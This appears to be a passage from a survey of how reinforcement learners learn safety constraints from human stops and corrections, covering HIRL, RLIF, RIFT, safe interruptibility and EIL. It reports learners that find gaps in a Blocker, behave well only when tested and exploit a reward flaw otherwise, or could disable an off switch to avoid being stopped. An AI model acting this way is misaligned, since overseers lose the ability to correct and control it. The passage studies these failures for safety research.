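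To test the formula, the researchers asked 100 volunteers to watch videos of an agent and mark when they would stop it. In three of the four videos for which the paper plots results, the median time they marked was close to the formula's prediction for at least one value of γ. This is a lenient test, because the best-fitting γ could differ between videos.

Another approach is to ask an evaluator to judge short stretches of behaviour. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) divides each trajectory into segments, and the evaluator labels a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe step. Longer segments can make each label more informative. If 1% of steps are unsafe, independently of one another, a label for ten steps carries 0.45 bits, compared with 0.08 for a single step. A label for 69 steps carries a full bit, because about half of such segments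 are unsafe, but an unsafe label doesn't identify which of the 69 steps were unsafe.

Chirra and colleagues give every step the label of its segment and train a classifier on the results. For a given state and action, the ideal classifier estimates the probability of safety as

p_safe = d_g / (d_g + d_b)

where d_g and d_b measure how often that step appears in safe and unsafe segments. A truly unsafe step appears only in unsafe segments, so the ideal classifier always catches it. A safe step that usually comes just before a violation may appear mostly in unsafe segments, and the classifier then marks it as unsafe too. Only segments of one step are guaranteed to prevent this mistake, and they require the most labelling. The mistake at least errs on the side of caution. If the data cover every state, a policy that stays within the limit according to the ideal classifier also stays within the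 true limit.

A learner can also work from one label for a whole trajectory. *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) trains a model to estimate, after each step, the probability that the trajectory is still safe. A step's score is the new probability divided by the previous one. If the estimates are 0.98, 0.95 and 0.19, the third step scores 0.2 and gets most of the blame. The scores never exceed 1, because the model assumes that later good behaviour can't undo a violation. In simulated control tasks, policies trained on these scores performed nearly as well as policies trained with the true constraint. However, a script supplied the labels, so the results don't show how well the method works when people label inconsistently.

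Some stops have nothing to do with danger. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, give the example of a supervisor who stops a robot because it has wandered into a room unrelated to its task. They use stops to speed up learning by ending a run, with no further reward, when the learner leaves the states an expert would visit. If the stops wrongly exclude some useful states, the best remaining policy falls short of the expert by at most

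H · Σ h(s)

where H is the number of steps, each worth up to one point, and h(s) is the probability that the expert visits excluded state s during a run. For a 100-step task in which these probabilities add up to 0.02, the loss is at most 2 points. This is a small price on the original task. But if the robot recorded the stop as a safety constraint, it would refuse to enter that room on a later errand that required it.

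### Cutting away candidate constraints

A correction can narrow down the constraint itself if the learner knows what form the constraint takes. In the method of Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, a robot repeatedly plans a short way ahead, takes the first action and plans again. A planned trajectory ξ is safe if

φ₀(ξ) + θ₁φ₁(ξ) + … + θᵣφᵣ(ξ) ≤ 0

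The features φ, such as functions of the robot's position, are known, but the r weights θ are not. Each possible set of weights is a point in an r-dimensional space, and the search starts with a box large enough to contain the right answer:

1. The robot plans with the weights at the centre of the remaining region. The algorithm defines the centre as that of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside.
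2. The person gives a correction such as "left" or "up". Only its direction matters, so she doesn't have to judge how far the robot should move.
3. The algorithm discards weights under which the correction would have made the plan worse, taking into account both the task and the distance from the limit. It also discards weights under which the plan was already unsafe, because it assumes that people correct a robot before it breaks a constraint.
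4. The robot plans again with the new centre.

Each cut passes through the centre, so it always removes a substantial part of the region. Xie and colleagues prove that at most a fraction 1 − 1/r of the volume remains. If V is the volume of the starting box and the acceptable answers include a ball of radius ρ, the number of corrections needed is at most

K = ln(τᵣρʳ / V) / ln(1 − 1/r), rounded up

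where τᵣ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in r dimensions.

In a test with a simulated pendulum, the method had to find two weights in a box of area 64, with ρ set to 0.02. The acceptable answers filled about 1/51,000 of the box, so finding them took log₂ 51,000 = 15.6 bits. With two weights, each correction removes at least half of the remaining region, which provides at least one bit, so 16 corrections are enough. Xie and colleagues give the bound as 17.28, apparently because their calculation omits τ₂, which is π. Over 50 runs, the method needed an average of 11.8 simulated corrections, while a method that also used the size of each correction needed 240. The guarantee weakens as the number of weights grows. With ten weights, it is only that each correction provides at least 0.15 bits.

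Fifteen volunteers then taught constraints to robots in two simulation games and one physical task. In successful trials, they needed relatively few corrections:

| Task | Success rate | Average corrections when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Fly a drone through a gate | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Move a robot arm through a slot | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Pour water from a moving robot arm | 84.0% | 6.9 |

Failures came mainly from wrong corrections. The proof assumes that corrections point the right way on average, and a wrong one can permanently remove the true constraint from the region.

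The drone also learned only the top edge of the gate. Its targets were above the gate, so it kept approaching the top edge and people corrected it there. Xie and colleagues expect it to fail if someone places a target below the gate. Corrections, like demonstrations, reveal only the limits that matter for the task. The volunteers could also reset a game when they thought the drone or arm had violated the constraint, but the algorithm doesn't use these resets to narrow the region.

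### Warnings from a few dozen stops

Feldman and colleagues don't try to find the earlier mistake or assume a formula for the constraint. Their method warns when the robot reaches a state similar to those in which a person has stopped it before:

1. A person watches the robot, usually in simulation, and stops any run that becomes unsafe. The algorithm stores the state at each of the N stops.
2. For each stored state, it calculates the distance to the nearest other stored state and sorts these N distances from smallest to largest.
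3. The user chooses an acceptable miss rate ε. The warning threshold is the distance at position (N + 1)(1 − ε) in the list, rounded up.
4. When the robot operates, the system gives a warning if its state is within that distance of any stored state.

With 25 stops and a miss rate of 20%, the threshold is the 21st smallest distance. The method relies on conformal prediction, a rank-based statistical technique. If the next unsafe state comes from the same distribution as the stored ones, its distance is equally likely to have any rank among theirs, so it's unlikely to exceed a threshold near the top. This holds for any measure of distance, although a poor measure causes more false alarms.

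The guarantee is that, on average over possible training sets, the system fails to warn in at most a fraction ε of the runs that the person would have stopped. It does not limit false alarms, so a system that always warned would satisfy it. Feldman and colleagues reduced false alarms by also measuring the distance to states from safe runs.

The number of stops, N, limits how strict the guarantee can be, because ε can't be smaller than 1/(N + 1). With 25 stops, the lowest miss rate that can be guaranteed is 3.8%, and guaranteeing 1% requires 99 stops. This makes rare vetoes a practical problem, however many bits each one carries.

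The guarantee also weakens if the robot begins to fail in new ways. Feldman and colleagues tested a simulated drone in a room with obstacles on both sides, with ε set to 5%. When the stored stops included both sides, even in unequal numbers, the miss rate stayed close to 5% as the drone's starting positions changed. When all the stored stops came from one side, the miss rate rose sharply as more flights started on the other side.

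Using the stops to change the robot's behaviour can cause the same problem. The original controller hit obstacles in 52% of simulated flights. A version that treated the warning region as forbidden still crashed in 32%, often at the corners of obstacles that the region didn't cover. A different controller crashed in 14%. It kept the original behaviour until its plan entered the warning region, then steered towards a recorded safe flight.

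## Training an AI to avoid being stopped

A record of stops can also train the learner itself. The simplest approach treats a stop as a bad outcome and rewards the learner for avoiding it, whatever the supervisor does next. What the learner learns then depends on when the supervisor steps in and on the learning algorithm.

### Human blocking and the Blocker

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) puts a person between the learner and its environment. In one example, a learner crosses a grid with lava pits to reach a goal worth 1 point. If it tries to move into lava, the person blocks the move, and the learner stays where it is and receives a reward of −200 or lower. The learner isn't told that a person intervened, so it learns only that the move leads to a very low reward.

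The person can do this well without perfect knowledge. Suppose her estimate of each action's long-run value is never wrong by more than β, and she blocks every action she rates more than 2β below her top-rated action. Abel and colleagues prove that she will never block the truly best action, and that every action she allows has a long-run value within 4β of the best.

Nobody can watch a learner for the millions of steps that reinforcement learning usually takes. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, therefore trained a program to take over the blocking. They define a catastrophic action as one that the supervisor considers unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training, which is close to an everyday prohibition. Their scheme, HIRL (Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning), has three stages:

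1. A person watches the learner play a slowed-down video game and checks each action before it takes effect. If the action is catastrophic, she substitutes a safe one, and the learner receives a penalty in place of the game's reward.
2. The software stores every state and proposed action, with a label for whether she blocked it. A neural network, the Blocker, learns to predict the label.
3. The Blocker replaces the person and never stops overseeing the learner. Its threshold is low enough to catch nearly every catastrophe, at the price of blocking some harmless actions.

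Saunders and Sastry themselves supervised the learners, for about four and a half hours per game. They chose catastrophes that a player can avert at the last moment, so the supervisor needed no skill at the game. The catastrophes were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shooting one's own defensive barriers in *Space Invaders*, and losing a life on the first level in *Road Runner*.

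Without oversight, learners caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With HIRL, they caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders* and still learned to play well. The *Pong* Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by learners it had not trained with, including a learner that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

Saunders and colleagues trained other learners that received the penalty but were not blocked from carrying out the action. In *Pong*, these learners never stopped causing catastrophes, even though the penalty was larger than anything they could win in a game. The cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it learns new things. Even after a learner had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 30%. A fully trained learner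 attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 games, but the attempts ceased when the researchers switched off further learning and random choice of actions. The Blocker could prevent catastrophes because it did not depend on what the learner remembered.

In *Road Runner*, a player who dies at the right moment can repeat the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. The learner could therefore score more by getting past the Blocker. The first Blocker prevented the usual form of this trick, but after 16 million frames the learner found that it could run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for its pursuer, the Coyote, to catch it. The Blocker's training data probably included too few similar positions for it to detect the danger, and the death rate rose almost to the level of a learner without oversight.

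Saunders and colleagues then looked through the Blocker's 20,000 training frames for labelling mistakes and spent 20 minutes correcting them. After retraining, the average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 without oversight. A few wrong labels had caused a large share of the deaths, but even the corrected Blocker did not prevent every death. The learner keeps trying new behaviour and repeats whatever earns more reward, so it in effect searches for cases that the Blocker gets wrong. A Blocker that does well on a fixed set of test frames may still fail when the learner searches for its mistakes in this way.

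### The cost of waiting for catastrophes

The Blocker needs examples of catastrophes, and the supervisor has to watch until the learner attempts enough of them. Saunders and colleagues estimate her time as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time she takes to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see. In *Pong*, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives a little over four hours.

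The ratio ρ was low because an untrained learner constantly entered the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to stay away, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the learner had been that careful from the start, a person would have had to watch continuously for about 110 days to collect the same 120 examples. With this method, the safer the learner is, the longer a person has to watch it. Saunders and colleagues estimate that in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which players can fall off ledges in many different rooms, a person would have to watch for at least a year before the learner had reached all the ledges.

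The penalty can also keep the learner away from the places where the supervisor needs examples. In *Space Invaders*, the learner starts on the left. After the supervisor blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties, and for many games it never went under the other two. The researchers estimated that collecting examples there would take 70 hours, so they started some games with the learner in the centre or on the right.

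This shortcut works if someone knows where the missing examples are and can safely put the learner there. Saunders and colleagues also suggest using learners that seek out catastrophes early, while a person is watching, and calling the supervisor only when the learner nears an unfamiliar situation. The second idea has the same weakness as the robot gates, since it depends on detecting every new kind of danger.

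### Stops as negative rewards

HIRL still needs the game's own reward. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) trains a learner using only the supervisor's decisions to intervene as reward. It is based on the observation that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. For instance, a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision has noticed the danger, but her hard braking is a poor example to copy.

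RLIF (Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback) gives a reward of −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest total reward. Because the algorithm counts later rewards, it can also lower the value of earlier steps that led to the intervention. Suppose the rally car enters a bend too fast, the penalised step comes ten steps later, and the discount is 0.9 per step. That entry then has a value of −0.9¹⁰ ≈ −0.35. If the learner also tries a slower entry and nobody intervenes, the slower entry has a value of 0, so the learner comes to choose it.

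After stepping in, the supervisor can choose the actions for a few steps. RLIF trains on those steps too, but it doesn't assume her actions are correct, so the learner can end up better than she is. To test this, Luo and colleagues simulated supervisors whose skill at acting was separate from their skill at judging. A simulated supervisor estimates how much reward her own proposed action and the learner's would each lead to. If her estimate for her own action is higher by more than a margin δ, she intervenes with a high probability β, such as 95%. Otherwise she intervenes with probability 1 − β.

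One supervisor's own policy scored about 20 on a simulated two-legged walking robot, where a good policy scores 100. A learner trained with HG-DAgger on that supervisor's corrections scored 12. With RLIF and the same supervisor policy, the learner scored 103 if the supervisor's judgment of when to intervene was accurate, 67 if it was moderately accurate, 34 if it was poor and 19 if the interventions were random.

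Luo and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. Let V be a policy's expected discounted reward under the true, unknown reward function. Then

V(best) − V(learned) ≤ min{V(best) − V(ref), V(best) − V(exp)} + δε / (1 − γ)

Here "exp" is the policy the supervisor uses when she acts, and "ref" is the policy that matches her judgment. The learned policy differs from each of these in some share of states, and ε is the larger of the two shares. The corresponding bound for DAgger contains only V(best) − V(exp).

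For example, suppose each step earns at most 1 point and γ is 0.99, so no policy can earn more than 100 points. Suppose also that the supervisor's own policy falls 40 points short of the best policy, and the policy that matches her judgment falls 5 points short. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the last term is 2, so the bound is 7 points for RLIF and 42 for DAgger.

The proof assumes that the learner finds the policy that best avoids interventions, that β is above one half, and that the supervisor would not intervene against her own policy or the one that matches her judgment. It also assumes that she watches for lost reward in every state. If she tolerates larger losses, δ grows and the bound soon becomes useless. With δ = 2 and ε = 0.5, the last term alone is 100 points, which is all the reward available. For a supervisor who steps in only to prevent crashes, δ may be far above 2.

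A person supervised a real robot arm on two tasks, taking control by touching a 3D mouse. The robot learned to fit a peg into a hole with a 1.5 mm tolerance in six rounds of training, or about 20 minutes, and succeeded in all 20 test trials. It learned to unfold a cloth in seven rounds and succeeded in 95% of trials.

In these experiments, the learner had more to learn from than the veto. Training began with 5 recorded trajectories on the real robot and 10 to 50 in simulation, and the data also included the supervisor's actions after each intervention. When a strong simulated supervisor intervened on the walking robot at random times, the learner scored 107, compared with 109 when the interventions were well timed. Random timing carries no information about the task, so most of that success must have come from the other data.

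### The geometry of avoiding stops

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies emergency stops without corrections. It examines which policies remain if the learner knows only that it should avoid being stopped.

They describe a policy by where it spends its time. Let d(s, a) be the share of time that the learner spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted, so that the shares add up to 1. Let φ(s, a) be the probability that the supervisor stops the learner when it takes that action there. The rate of stops is then

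I(d) = Σ d(s, a) · φ(s, a)

If the learner spends 10% of its time on an action that the supervisor stops half the time, that action contributes 0.05. The formula is linear, so doubling the time spent on an action doubles its contribution.

Not every set of shares is possible, since the learner can't spend time in a state without first getting there. If any random policy is allowed, the possible sets form a polytope, a flat-sided shape that usually has many more than three dimensions. The rate of stops is linear in the shares, so it is lowest on a face of this shape, which can be a corner, an edge or a whole side. Pronovost and colleagues call this the minimal-intervention face.

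The size of the face depends on which actions the supervisor stops. If she stops every action that differs from the best policy, the face is a single point, and a learner that avoids stops must do the task perfectly. If she stops only one particular mistake, the face contains a wide range of policies, good and bad. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative her stops are by the largest difference in true reward between two policies on the face. Avoiding stops is enough when this difference is small, but when it is large, the learner can avoid every stop and still fail at the task.

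On the four-by-four floor, suppose B1 is the only forbidden tile and the supervisor stops the robot only when it tries to enter that tile. The robot can avoid being stopped by taking the five-move detour to D1 or by going back and forth between A1 and A2. If a run lasts at most 100 moves and the robot loses a point for each move, the detour scores 95 points higher, but the supervisor never stops the robot in either case.

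The face can also rule out actions that the supervisor never stops. She may not object yet when a car enters a bend too fast, but if a skid and a stop are bound to follow, no policy on the face enters the bend at that speed. If at least one policy avoids all stops, avoiding them amounts to solving a smaller task with every such action removed.

All policies within this smaller task do equally well at avoiding stops, so RLIF's choice among them depends on the small bonus that its form of reinforcement learning gives for varied, random behaviour. Pronovost and colleagues prove that, when this bonus is very small, RLIF acts in the smaller task as if every action had a reward of zero. It chooses the most random policy that avoids stops, whether or not that policy gets anything done.

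They demonstrated this with a simulated lunar lander and a supervisor who stopped it when it descended too fast near the ground. The RLIF learner avoided being stopped by staying away from the ground. It never violated the constraint, but it failed at the task because it never landed.

This result is consistent with RLIF's guarantee, which assumes a supervisor who objects to any sizeable loss of reward in any state. Hovering forever would be such a loss, but the lander's supervisor objected only to a dangerous descent. People whose job is to prevent accidents probably supervise more the way she did.

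### RIFT and the prior policy

The remedy that Pronovost and colleagues propose is to start from a policy that already knows something about the task and change it no more than the stops require. This prior policy, π₀, can come from behavioural cloning. Their method, RIFT (Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning), maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ ( −φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω · KL(π(sₜ) ‖ π₀(sₜ)) ) ]

The first term penalises stops, and the second penalises departures from the prior policy, measured by the KL divergence. The weight ω is small; in the lander experiments it was 0.001, while the penalty for each stop was 1.

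As ω approaches zero, RIFT also solves the smaller task without the stopped actions, but with a reward of log π₀(a | s) instead of RLIF's zero. Actions that were more likely under the prior policy therefore get a higher reward. Suppose that near the ground the prior policy gives a slow descent a probability of 60%, a fast descent 30% and hovering 10%, and the supervisor stops fast descents. The rewards are then −0.51 for a slow descent and −2.30 for hovering. If only this step counted, RIFT would choose the slow descent 86% of the time, whereas RLIF would choose each of the two remaining actions half the time.

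Pronovost and colleagues prove that the best policy under this kind of objective never has a higher rate of stops than the prior policy, and has a strictly lower one unless the prior policy's rate was already the lowest possible. RLIF lacks this guarantee, because too large a bonus for randomness can increase the rate of stops. But for any ω above zero, RIFT's penalty for stops is traded off against staying close to the prior policy, and it becomes a strict limit only as ω approaches zero.

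In simulation, RIFT outperformed RLIF with the lander, a two-legged walker and the half cheetah, across supervisors with different tolerances. The difference was largest when the stops were uninformative and the prior policy was good. With highly informative stops, RLIF also did well. In these tests, the RLIF learners received only stops, without the corrections that Luo and colleagues' learners could use.

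Late stops hurt RLIF much more. Pronovost and colleagues delayed each stop by a fixed number of steps. With the lander, the success rates were:

| Delay in steps | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 99% |
| 8 | 27% | 100% |
| 20 | 35% | 99% |
| 32 | 1% | 99% |
| 64 | 2% | 99% |

RLIF's success rate varied widely between training runs at the shorter delays, so the small rise between 8 and 20 steps is probably noise. RIFT probably stayed steady largely because the prior policy keeps the lander heading for the ground even when a late stop penalises the wrong action.

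RIFT also performed well despite missed stops. When the simulated supervisor missed 99% of the steps at which it should have stopped the run, RIFT succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 20% for RLIF. Mistaken stops did more damage because each one ended the run, so the learner got no data on what would have happened next. When about 80% of otherwise successful runs ended in a mistaken stop, RIFT still succeeded 92% of the time. When 99% of them did, its success rate fell to 61%, about the same as RLIF's.

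The prior policy has to supply information that the stops lack. Pronovost and colleagues built a prior policy that had learned only from stops. It succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT hardly improved it. Pronovost and colleagues also prove that no rule for choosing among the policies on the face suits every task. If the face contains more than one pattern of behaviour, some reward function makes the chosen one suboptimal. RIFT also can't learn about a danger that neither the stops nor the prior policy covers. When the supervisor stopped the lander only for problems with its horizontal motion, some of the RIFT learners crashed into the ground.

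However, RIFT can also learn behavior that the prior policy lacks. In another test, the supervisor stopped descents at speeds that even the expert policy used. RIFT learned to descend more slowly than the expert, and it sometimes circled back for a second attempt, which neither the expert nor the prior policy had done.

All the supervisors in these experiments were programs, which let Pronovost and colleagues control exactly when stops occurred but leaves open how RIFT would perform with a human supervisor. The programs had a fixed delay or a fixed rate of random errors, while a person may get tired, start to trust the machine or change her mind about what is acceptable.

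### When the learner should ignore a stop

A learner can have a reason to avoid stops even if nobody penalises them. Reinforcement learning software usually treats the end of a run as the end of all reward, so when a stop ends the run, the learner loses all the reward it would have earned later. Pronovost and colleagues tested this on the lander by setting the penalty for stops to zero while still treating each stop as the end of the task. The learner should have kept to its prior policy, but it learned to avoid stops and its success rate collapsed. In RIFT they therefore record that the supervisor cut the run short, and let the learner count the reward it could have expected had the run continued.

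*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a case where a robot clearly shouldn't learn to avoid interruptions. A warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, its owner has to shut it down and carry it indoors, and it earns nothing. The interruptions reduce the expected reward for going outside from 1 to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside. But the owner wants the boxes brought in, and she interrupts the robot because of the rain, not because it has done something wrong.

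They call a learner safely interruptible if, after any number of interruptions, it comes to act as well as if it would never be interrupted again. Such a learner has no reason to prevent interruptions or to seek them. Whether an algorithm has this property depends on how it values the future:

- Q-learning scores an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available next. If the supervisor forces a worse action at that point, the score doesn't change. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible.
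- Sarsa, another standard algorithm, uses the value of the action that actually comes next, including one that the supervisor forces. It therefore learns that some places lead to costly interruptions and may avoid them. It becomes safely interruptible if it uses the action it would have chosen itself.

A learner that is indifferent to interruptions does not learn a safety constraint from them. Suppose again that B1 is the only forbidden tile, and the supervisor holds the robot at A1 for one move whenever it tries to enter B1, with no penalty beyond the lost move. A learner that ignores the override still values the direct route at three moves, so it keeps trying to enter B1 and will get in as soon as she looks away. If the learner instead takes the override into account, it will choose the detour, but it would also have a reason to disable her controls if it could.

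The proof for Q-learning also requires the learner to keep carrying out every action in every state. Orseau and Armstrong therefore keep the probability of interruption below 1 during learning and let it approach 1 only gradually. A supervisor who must never let the robot onto B1 can't meet this condition.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to any situation in which the executed action may differ from the chosen one. Its modified-action Markov decision process adds to the usual description of a task the probability P(a | π, s) that action a is executed in state s when the learner's policy is π. Without any override, this probability equals π(a | s). The supervisor may decide whether to override based on the whole policy, for instance by first testing how the learner behaves in other situations.

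In one of their experiments, the learner chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and in each it can either complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. In the simulation, honesty earns 0 and exploiting the flaw earns 1. In the real task, honesty earns 2 and exploiting the flaw earns 3. Before the learner acts in the real task, the supervisor checks what it would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, she aborts the real task, and the learner receives −3.

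| Algorithm | Task chosen | In the simulation | In the real task | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and modified Sarsa | Real | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit the flaw | −3, after an abort |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits the flaw | Would exploit the flaw | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes the task | Exploits the flaw | 3 |

Evolution strategies try many variants of a whole policy and favour those that earn the most reward with the supervisor in place, so they found a policy that behaves well when tested and exploits the flaw when it isn't being tested. Ordinary Sarsa takes future overrides into account but ignores the one that might affect its current action, so it retreated to the simulation, where nobody checks its behaviour. Q-learning was overridden every time. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning is one of the preferable algorithms here,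 despite its low reward, because its failures show the supervisor that the reward function is flawed.

Langlois and Everitt show that whether an algorithm ignores overrides depends on whether the quantity it maximises includes the effect of the override. Earlier researchers had suspected that it depends on whether the algorithm learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about a different one, as Q-learning does. But the modified Sarsa learns about its own policy and still ignores overrides.

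An algorithm that treats every forced action as irrelevant also disregards damage to its own control. In one further test, a learner could disable its off switch. In another, it could drink whisky that earned a small reward but made most of its later actions random. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa did not disable the switch, but they drank the whisky. Ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies did the opposite. To make an algorithm ignore overrides but not the whisky's effect, designers can treat that effect as part of the environment and only the supervisor's override as a modified action.

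An algorithm of this kind is indifferent to overrides only if they carry no penalty. It treats RLIF's −1 like any other reward, so even Q-learning would learn to avoid it, by disabling the switch or acting out of the supervisor's sight if those options were available. A designer who wants a learner that doesn't resist being stopped could leave out the penalty and store the vetoes in a separate program, as HIRL does with its Blocker. The learner would then keep proposing forbidden actions, and gaps in the Blocker's training would let some through.

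## Learning from the stop, the correction and the silence together

HG-DAgger trains on the supervisor's corrections and discards the rest of the drive, while RLIF takes its reward from the stop alone. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) proposed Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which uses the stop, the correction and the stretches in which the supervisor did nothing. EIL trains the system to drive well enough that nobody needs to take over, rather than to match the expert everywhere.

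### Sorting an episode

EIL sorts the steps of each episode on the assumption that the supervisor takes over as soon as the learner leaves G, the region of states and actions she considers good enough:

1. The learner's steps up to shortly before the takeover count as good enough.
2. The learner's last few steps before the takeover count as bad. The programmer sets the fraction, α_L.
3. The supervisor's steps count as corrections to copy. The programmer can also mark the first fraction α_E of them as bad, because a driver who takes over in a skid acts well from a position the car should never have reached.

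The learner gives every action a score Q(s, a), where a high score means a bad action, and always picks the action with the lowest score. In reinforcement learning Q estimates future reward, but here it only has to satisfy three inequalities:

- Q(s, a) ≤ B for good-enough steps
- Q(s, a) > B for bad steps
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for each correction a and every other action a′ in that state

B is a fixed threshold, which Spencer and colleagues set to 0. There may be no score that satisfies every inequality, so training minimises the total amount by which the score misses them:

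ℓ = Σ_good max(0, Q(s, a) − B) + Σ_bad max(0, B − Q(s, a)) + λ Σ_corrections Σ_a′ max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′))

The number λ sets the weight of the corrections. After each round the algorithm adds the new episode to all the earlier ones and retrains, as DAgger does.

Suppose a car can steer left, straight or right. It drifts towards the right-hand edge until the supervisor takes over at step 8. The programmer marks the learner's last two steps as bad and sets α_E to zero. With invented scores, the episode looks like this:

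| Step | Driver and action | Score | Label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learner, straight | −0.8 | Good enough | 0 |
| 2 | Learner, straight | −0.6 | Good enough | 0 |
| 3 | Learner, straight | −0.5 | Good enough | 0 |
| 4 | Learner, straight | −0.2 | Good enough | 0 |
| 5 | Learner, right | 0.3 | Good enough | 0.3 |
| 6 | Learner, right | 0.1 | Bad | 0 |
| 7 | Learner, right | −0.4 | Bad | 0.4 |
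| 8 | Supervisor, left | 0.2 (straight −0.1, right 0.5) | Correction | 0.3 |
| 9 | Supervisor, left | −0.3 (straight 0.1, right 0.4) | Correction | 0 |
| 10 | Supervisor, straight | −0.7 (left −0.5, right −0.2) | Correction | 0 |

With λ = 1, the total loss is 1.0. Training will raise the score of turning right at step 7, which was too low for a bad action. At step 8, it will push the score of "left" below that of "straight", which the learner would still have chosen. But it will also lower the score of turning right at step 5, the first turn towards the edge. The algorithm treats that turn as good enough because it came one step before the actions it counts as bad.

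The loss is also zero when every action scores exactly B, so a programmer needs to add a small margin to the inequalities to rule out that solution.

### Why copying recoveries is not enough

EIL inherits DAgger's guarantee that, after enough rounds, at least one of the policies does nearly as well as the best single policy in hindsight on the states that the policy itself reaches. The proof also works for any part of the loss separately, from which Spencer and colleagues derive three corollaries.

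If the algorithm uses only the good and bad labels, the learner can stay inside G almost as well as the best available policy. This requires no corrections, so an emergency stop button would be enough. But the guarantee covers only staying inside G, so a learner could meet it without doing the task, like Pronovost and colleagues' hovering lunar lander.

If the algorithm uses only the corrections, as HG-DAgger does, the learner can copy the recoveries almost perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding situations that need them. When the algorithm uses both parts, the guarantee covers the combined loss.

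Spencer and colleagues prove the second corollary's warning with a small example, which translates easily into driving. A car starts in the middle of the road and can either stay there or steer to the edge. Whenever it reaches the edge, the supervisor takes over and swerves back. Counting one point for every bad state and every wrongly copied action, the four possible policies score as follows:

| In the middle | At the edge | Loss from good and bad labels | Loss from corrections |
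|---|---|---|---|
| Steer to the edge | Swerve back | 2 | 0 |
| Steer to the edge | Carry on | 2 | 1 |
| Stay in the middle | Swerve back | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the middle | Carry on | 0 | 0 |

A learner that trains on corrections alone minimises the values in the last column, where the first policy ties for best. A car following that policy has learned to swerve back from the edge but not to stay off it, and the supervisor has to take over on every drive. Collecting more corrections doesn't help, because they all demonstrate swerves. HG-DAgger's initial demonstrations can show the car how to stay in the middle, but only in the places they cover.

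The full EIL loss rules out the first two policies. It can't distinguish the last two, because a car that never reaches the edge gets no correction there. One of them would fail to recover if a gust of wind pushed the car off course.

### The driving experiments

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car that chose among 64 preset manoeuvres. It scored each manoeuvre with a weighted sum of a few features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle and the sharpness of the turn. The planner worked 15 steps ahead, about three metres, so they marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad.

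In simulation, where a program with hand-tuned weights acted as the supervisor, EIL learned a straight hallway and a sharp right turn with fewer expert steps and less driving than cloning, DAgger or HG-DAgger. A person then supervised the real car on the right turn, for 24 rounds of up to 70 steps:

| Method | Expert steps until collisions stopped | Total steps until collisions stopped | Final jerkiness | Mean distance to obstacles |
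|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Still colliding after 1,680 | Still colliding after 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.34 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.44 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.40 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.68 m |

HG-DAgger stopped colliding after half as much driving as EIL, and its final policy kept slightly further from obstacles, but EIL drove more smoothly. HG-DAgger's car weaved because its data consisted largely of abrupt recoveries, whereas EIL also learned from the smooth driving that the supervisor had left alone. On the real car, then, learning from the supervisor's silence improved smoothness more than safety, and the corollary's warning did not hold for collisions.

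In the conference's published reviews of the paper by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, one reviewer suggested that EIL was slower because it had two goals, avoiding collisions and driving straight. Another thought the comparison might be unfair to HG-DAgger, given the unequal amounts of data. A third pointed out that the inequality for corrections fails if the supervisor sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. The score of "left" would then have to be both lower and higher than that of "right".

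### MILE and the decision to intervene

EIL treats all silent steps before the final few as equally acceptable. Korkmaz and Bıyık's *MILE* (Model-based Intervention Learning) instead estimates how likely the supervisor was to step in at each moment. She usually has to decide before she knows what the robot will do next, so her decision depends on what she expects to happen. She will probably take over if the robot moves quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter, but she may wait if the jar is plastic.

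Suppose she would choose action a herself. The model gives the probability that she takes over as

P(takeover | s, a) = Φ( Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c )

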